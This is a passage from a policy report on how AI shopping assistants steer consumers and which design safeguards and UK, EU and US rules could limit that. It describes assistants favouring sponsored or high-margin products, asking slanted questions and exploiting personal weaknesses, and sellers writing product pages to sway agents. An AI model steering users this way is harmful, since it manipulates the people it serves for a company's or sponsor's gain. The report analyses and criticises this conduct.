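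3. Would the real reason for the influence surprise her? If she took a sales tactic for neutral advice, presume that it was wrong.
4. Did it exploit something personal, such as loneliness or money worries? If so, treat it as more serious, and don't accept a label as an excuse.
5. If nobody intended the effect, could the company have foreseen it, and did it check? If it could have but didn't, it was negligent.
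6. Had she agreed to this kind of influence before it began? If she had, and nobody misled her, the presumption in question 3 no longer applies.
7. Is she worse off by her earlier preferences, her present ones or both? If by both, the influence harmed her. If only by her earlier ones, and the previous questions revealed nothing wrong, she has acquired a new taste and nobody has wronged her.

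## Limiting unwanted influence through design and law

A company can make wrongful influence less likely by deciding in advance what information its assistant may access and what it may ask and write. Researchers have tested parts of most of the safeguards below, but usually on simulated shoppers or in studies of other questions.

### Keeping payment out of the conversation

An assistant that has no data on sponsors, commissions or profit margins can't favour a product because of them, but the company has to withhold these data from every part of the system. Li's slanted questions swayed a recommender that had no data on which product was sponsored, because the model that wrote the questions did have that data. A shop could make the same mistake by keeping payments out of its ranking while letting its advertising department suggest questions.

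Payment can also influence recommendations when the company chooses between versions of the assistant. Keeping the version that earns the most can favour high-margin products through the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found, so the team making the choice shouldn't judge versions by advertising or commission revenue.

The main argument against this safeguard is its cost, since ads and commissions help pay for free assistants. The safeguard also doesn't make an assistant neutral, since even ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending in Zac and Gal's experiment.

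### Choosing questions by their value to the shopper

In Li's simulations, a neutral follow-up question removed almost all the harm caused by an earlier slanted question. A real shop sells too many products for any question to be neutral among them all, but the shop could score each possible question by how much the answer would improve the shopper's purchase.

Li's two headphones shoppers illustrate this. If the recommender asks nothing and gives the three features equal weight, pair B scores 0.639 and pair A 0.633, so both shoppers get B. Its average value to them is (0.525 + 0.801) / 2, or 0.663. After the question about comfort and battery life, both still get B, so that question is worth nothing to them. Asking them to compare the first feature with comfort gives each the right pair and raises the average to 0.781, so that question is worth about 0.12.

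A shop could record these scores, and an auditor could check whether the assistant asks low-scoring questions more often when a sponsor benefits. The scores depend on which shoppers the company assumes it has, so the auditor would need to check that assumption too. They also treat the shopper's priorities as fixed, although a question about comfort might make her care more about comfort.

Extra questions take up the shopper's time, and a company that trains its assistant on thumbs-up ratings may lose the useful ones.

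### Treating the alternatives alike

Salvi and colleagues' chatbots often attached warnings to rival books or described them flatly. A company can prevent this by making the assistant fill in the same fields for every product, such as price, main strength and most common complaint. The assistant should mark any field for which it has no information.

Some indirect evidence supports this. The chatbot that had to hide its aim and keep its descriptions similar in length was less persuasive than the others. But it still sold many more sponsored books than the plain chatbot, so keeping descriptions similar in length is not enough to prevent the influence.

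Equal treatment can mislead people when products aren't equally good. Headphones whose hinges often break need a longer warning than a sturdy pair. Rules should therefore specify what the assistant must report about each product, but let it judge a product unfavourably.

### Showing reasons and letting people correct them

If an assistant explains that it put a pair first because the shopper takes the train, she can tell it that she now works from home. HorizonBench gives some support for such corrections. They made the models more accurate, but many errors remained.

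People can correct only what they notice. Someone looking for a dog costume doesn't see the clown costumes that her profile removed, so an editable profile should also list what it has hidden. The reason given for a ranking also has to be true. A language model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the ranking. If the explanation cites a shopper's remark about a train, for example, the company should delete the remark, run the ranking again and see whether the order changes.

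The reasons an assistant gives for its recommendations can also change how people see themselves, as targeted ads did in Summers and colleagues' studies. Saying "You said you take the train" may be safer than saying "You're a commuter" because the assistant repeats a fact without telling the shopper what kind of person she is, though this is a guess.

### Disclosing the motive

A "Sponsored" label, the most common safeguard and one of the few that researchers have tested on people, left most of the chatbot's influence in place. Telling people about the company's profit motive may have more effect. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products recommended by AI, compared with those recommended by humans.

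This gives companies a reason to avoid such disclosures. It also doesn't show that people made better choices, because general suspicion makes good recommendations less appealing as much as bad ones. Specific figures could help a shopper more. If she knew that the shop earns $24 on the $160 pair and $4 on the $90 pair, she would know which way the advice might lean and by how much. Greubel and colleagues' warning about a bank's bonus lacked this information and made no measurable difference.

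### Keeping a hold-out group after launch

Penalising preference shifts during training relies on estimates that may be wrong, so a company also needs to compare users with a hold-out group after launch. Spotify's podcast experiment and the Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign show that companies can run such comparisons, although neither measured people's tastes directly.

Large companies can do this more easily than small ones. In the earlier example, detecting a 1-point shift took more than 6,000 people per group. If one person in ten answers the survey, the company has to hold out about 60,000 people. That is 0.015% of the 400 million people who used Alexa for Shopping in a year, but more than the customer base of many small shops. Those shops could pool their results if they use the same assistant.

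A hold-out group also leaves some novices without useful advice. The company may welcome the influence it finds, so it should decide before the test how large a shift would make it change the assistant, and give the results to an outside auditor.

### Helping people choose or choosing for them

All these safeguards leave the final comparison to the shopper. A company could instead let an agent pick one product for her to approve. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares the two approaches in an economic model.

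The model has three sellers, whose products are of high, middle and low quality. A shop hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales, while the AI system can also find the third elsewhere. The system has exact information on how much each shopper would pay for quality, and it ranks products by their true value to her, ignoring the shop's revenue. As an assistant, it shows her the top two products, while as an agent it selects the top one, which she buys if it is worth its price to her.

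Shoppers in the model give full weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality, and less weight to the other. The attribute that stands out is the one with the larger proportional difference between the two products. Guo and colleagues call the reduced weight δ and focus on values between 0.5 and 1. When price stands out, a shopper who would pay *θ* for each point of quality perceives a product of quality *q* and price *p* as worth δ*θq* − *p*, although its true value to her is *θq* − *p*.

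Suppose a shopper would pay $30 for each point of quality, but only $18, or 60% as much, when price stands out. The prices below are invented to show how she chooses, whereas in the model, competition between the sellers sets prices.

| What she compares | Quality | Price | How good it seems | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the assistant** | | | | |
| Best pair | 10 | $160 | $20 | $140 |
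| Basic pair | 3 | $40 | $14 | $50 |
| **With the assistant** | | | | |
| Best pair | 10 | $150 | $30 | $150 |
| Middle pair | 8 | $110 | $34 | $130 |

Without the assistant, she buys the best pair and gains $140. With it, the best pair is $10 cheaper and ranked first, but she buys the middle pair and gains only $130. Before, the best pair cost $120 more than its rival for seven extra points of quality, or about $17 a point, which was less than the $18 a point she was willing to pay. Now she compares it with the middle pair, and it seems overpriced because it costs $40 more for two extra points, or $20 a point.

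An assistant can rank every product correctly and still leave some shoppers worse off than they were without it, even when shoppers as a group gain. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. An auditor who compares recommendations with product quality would find no fault with such an assistant.

The assistant could prevent the mistake by leaving the middle pair off the list, but it would be hiding a good product to control what she buys. It would be more honest to help her compare the pairs by pointing out that the better one costs $40 more and that, by her own account, the two extra points are worth $60 to her. Guo and colleagues didn't model this approach, and it works only if the assistant has a good estimate of what quality is worth to her.

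An agent would pick the best pair, which is worth $150 to her at these prices. But sellers might charge more if agents did the choosing. In the model without AI, both prices are proportional to δ, the weight shoppers give quality, so when shoppers count quality at 60%, sellers charge 60% of what they could if shoppers counted it fully. Underrating quality therefore keeps prices down. An agent doesn't underrate quality, and using one can raise prices when the shop hosts the high- and middle-quality products and the low-quality one is a poor substitute.

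An assistant can raise prices too. The middle-quality seller charges everyone the same price, so cutting it to attract thrifty shoppers also reduces what the seller earns from wealthier ones. The seller may instead give up on the thrifty shoppers, who see its product on their lists but buy the low-quality one. Showing shoppers more products therefore doesn't guarantee stronger competition.

In the model, no AI design is better for the shop than an agent, with the shop hosting the high- and middle-quality products. But this arrangement can leave both the shop and shoppers as a group worse off than the shop's best arrangement without AI.

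The model assumes that people's tastes are fixed and that the system knows them, so it is most informative about purchases where people already know what they want. An agent that reorders soap comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions. An agent buying someone's first noise-cancelling headphones would have to guess how much she values quiet, and she would miss comparing the options herself, which might have helped her find out.

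### A true but one-sided conversation

Honest companies may adopt these safeguards voluntarily, but others will need legal pressure. To compare the rules, suppose a manufacturer secretly pays a shop to promote the $160 headphones. The shop's assistant says only true things, but it asks only about noise cancellation and mentions an uncomfortable fit only for the $90 pair, although people complain about the fit of both.

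| Rule, as of December 2026 | What an enforcer must prove | Does it cover this conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law (in force) | The shop misled people, or left out information they needed, and this would probably change an average consumer's decision | Probably |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (in force) | Much the same | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | A manipulative or deceptive technique distorted a decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not, because $70 is too small a loss |
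| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | The platform didn't label an ad or explain its ranking | Only the missing disclosures |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Article 10: the interface was likely to deceive, manipulate or distort behaviour. Article 26: an agent didn't disclose a payment or conflict of interest | Possibly under Article 10; under Article 26 if the assistant can also buy |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act (in force) | The shop was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice | Probably, if the advice seemed impartial |
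| US AI AGENT Act (bill) | The agent's provider put its own interests first | Probably, if the assistant counts as an agent under the bill |

The secret payment makes this a fairly easy case. If the shop promotes the $160 pair only because it earns a higher margin on them, an enforcer will find it harder to show that shoppers lacked information they needed, because most people expect shops to promote profitable goods. They may not expect this from an assistant presented as a personal adviser.

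### United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. Companies must avoid misleading people through their agents' statements or omissions. The CMA can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may make them compensate customers.

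One of the CMA's examples is a service that asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. It should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The guidance also recommends testing agents before launch, for example by giving different versions to different users, and monitoring them afterwards. A company that follows this advice will have records of how its assistant influences people, and an investigator could ask for them. The law firm Cripps points out that the guidance has no statutory force but clearly indicates how the CMA intends to enforce the law.

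In the accompanying research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and that detailed personalisation could make it harder to see when the agent is steering customers. The CMA considers steering likely to be unlawful if it harms people's economic interests. It suggests safeguards for personal shopping agents, including disclosing incentives, keeping strong audit logs and asking the customer to confirm high-risk actions.

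Experiments can supply much of the proof that British law requires, because an enforcer only has to show a likely effect on the average consumer, without identifying the shoppers an assistant steered. The shop could argue that the average consumer, whom the law treats as reasonably well informed and observant, is already sceptical of sales talk.

A change of taste is harder to challenge than a false belief. If the headphones shopper now values quiet at more than $70, the shop can argue she got good value. An enforcer would then have to rely on the undisclosed payment or the missing facts about the $90 pair.

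### European rules already in force

The EU's main rule here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading statements and omissions much as British law does. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking, whatever their effect on shoppers. The ban would be simple to apply to paid placements on a search page, but it's less clear whether an assistant's recommendation in a conversation counts as a search result.

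Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A company can break this rule without intending to, because the rule also covers systems that have this effect without being designed for it. The enforcer has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

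The harm requirement excludes most shopping. An assistant that talks someone in debt into an expensive loan might meet it, and Article 5 separately prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Overpaying for headphones almost certainly doesn't qualify, unless an enforcer can persuade a court to add up small losses across many buyers.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as marketplaces, to label ads, explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and tell users about any options for changing those criteria. The largest platforms must also offer recommendations that don't use profiling. Regulators can check compliance without studying users' choices, but a platform can comply fully and still ask shoppers one-sided questions. It's also uncertain how far these rules apply to a chatbot that isn't part of a marketplace.

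Article 25 of the same act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But it exempts practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, so it adds little for shopping.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and add rules for digital markets. The Commission explains in its memorandum on the proposal (2026) that the directive predates the data and attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

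Article 10 would ban interfaces designed or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, closing the gap Article 25 left. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so enforcers would not have to prove separately that it changed people's decisions.

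A chat window is an interface, but courts would have to decide whether the choice of questions is part of its design. The proposal's blacklist of ten manipulative designs doesn't seem to help. The examples Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. A polite question about noise cancellation does none of these. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

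Article 12 would restrict advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An assistant that learns about an adult's money worries and uses them to sell her something would therefore probably fall outside Article 12, although the general ban on unfair practices could still apply.

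The most relevant provision is Article 26, on software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Shoppers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Regardless of this setting, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the shopper's confirmation. The law firm William Fry notes in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own within its instructions, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time.

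This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because people use agents to save themselves the trouble of confirming things. But the disclosure would come at the end, after a slanted question has shaped what the shopper wants. The article would not cover assistants that only give advice and can't buy anything. It would also exclude financial services, even though Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment gives the clearest evidence that biased AI advice costs people money.

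In CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch warned that an agent run by a merchant may have an incentive to steer people towards the merchant's own products. He wants different rules for agents built into a marketplace and independent agents. Article 26 covers both kinds, although William Fry reports that its recitals mention a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict.

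The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. In the cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued during the consultation that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech platforms*. That is partly true of the secretly sponsored headphones, which the 2005 directive probably covers. But enforcers often have to make a complex case for unfairness under that directive, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) says in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* that this approach hasn't stopped manipulative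 designs from spreading.

She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and mainly objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features such as endless scrolling, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people until somebody proposes weakening the law. Editable taste profiles could have the same problem if shoppers have to find and maintain them.

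The proposal also recognises people as vulnerable if their circumstances are grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability isn't limited to categories such as age and disability. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that ordinary tiredness, loneliness or financial pressure can also change how people respond to selling. People are likely to mention all of these to a conversational assistant, but the proposed wording might exclude most of them.

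### United States

A general law, which many states have copied, lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive practices. The FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that it matters to their choice. In 2020 the student-loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had presented its rankings as objective while selling higher places in them. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant that presents paid recommendations as impartial advice.

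A company's promises can make a deception case against it easier. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and the FTC could check that specific claim against the company's internal records. Without a promise or a hidden payment, a truthful but selective conversation is harder to challenge as deceptive.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices if it proves that they cause substantial injury, that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighs it. Unlike the AI Act's test, this one can count a small loss to many people as substantial injury. But the shop could argue that people can avoid the loss by reading reviews or comparing prices elsewhere.

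American authorities have brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Texas settled with a company over claims about the accuracy of its medical AI. Those cases concerned companies' claims about their products, whereas a case about shopping advice would require evidence of how the assistant treats rival products.

The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would go further by giving agents and, in effect, their providers duties like those of a trustee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Providers would have to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions, keep auditable records, and not use her data for advertising. They would also have to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register or seek penalties for each affected user.

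Under these duties, an enforcer could challenge a slanted question just because the provider asked it for a sponsor's benefit, even if every statement was true. No other rule discussed here covers such questions as directly. But Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill only in July 2026, and it is still in committee. It also assumes that people get their agents from independent providers, and leaves special rules for a platform's own agents to the FTC.

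The bill would also require large platforms to admit outside agents on fair terms, which would make it easier for shoppers to get a second opinion. For now, outside agents' access depends partly on the courts. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, according to Legal 500. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under the federal computer fraud law, the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems.

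Sellers could still influence an independent agent by writing product pages that appeal to it, as in Allouah and colleagues' mousepad experiment. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to be hard to distinguish legitimate persuasion from improper interference in such cases. Busch notes that European law protects consumers from manipulative designs but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them.
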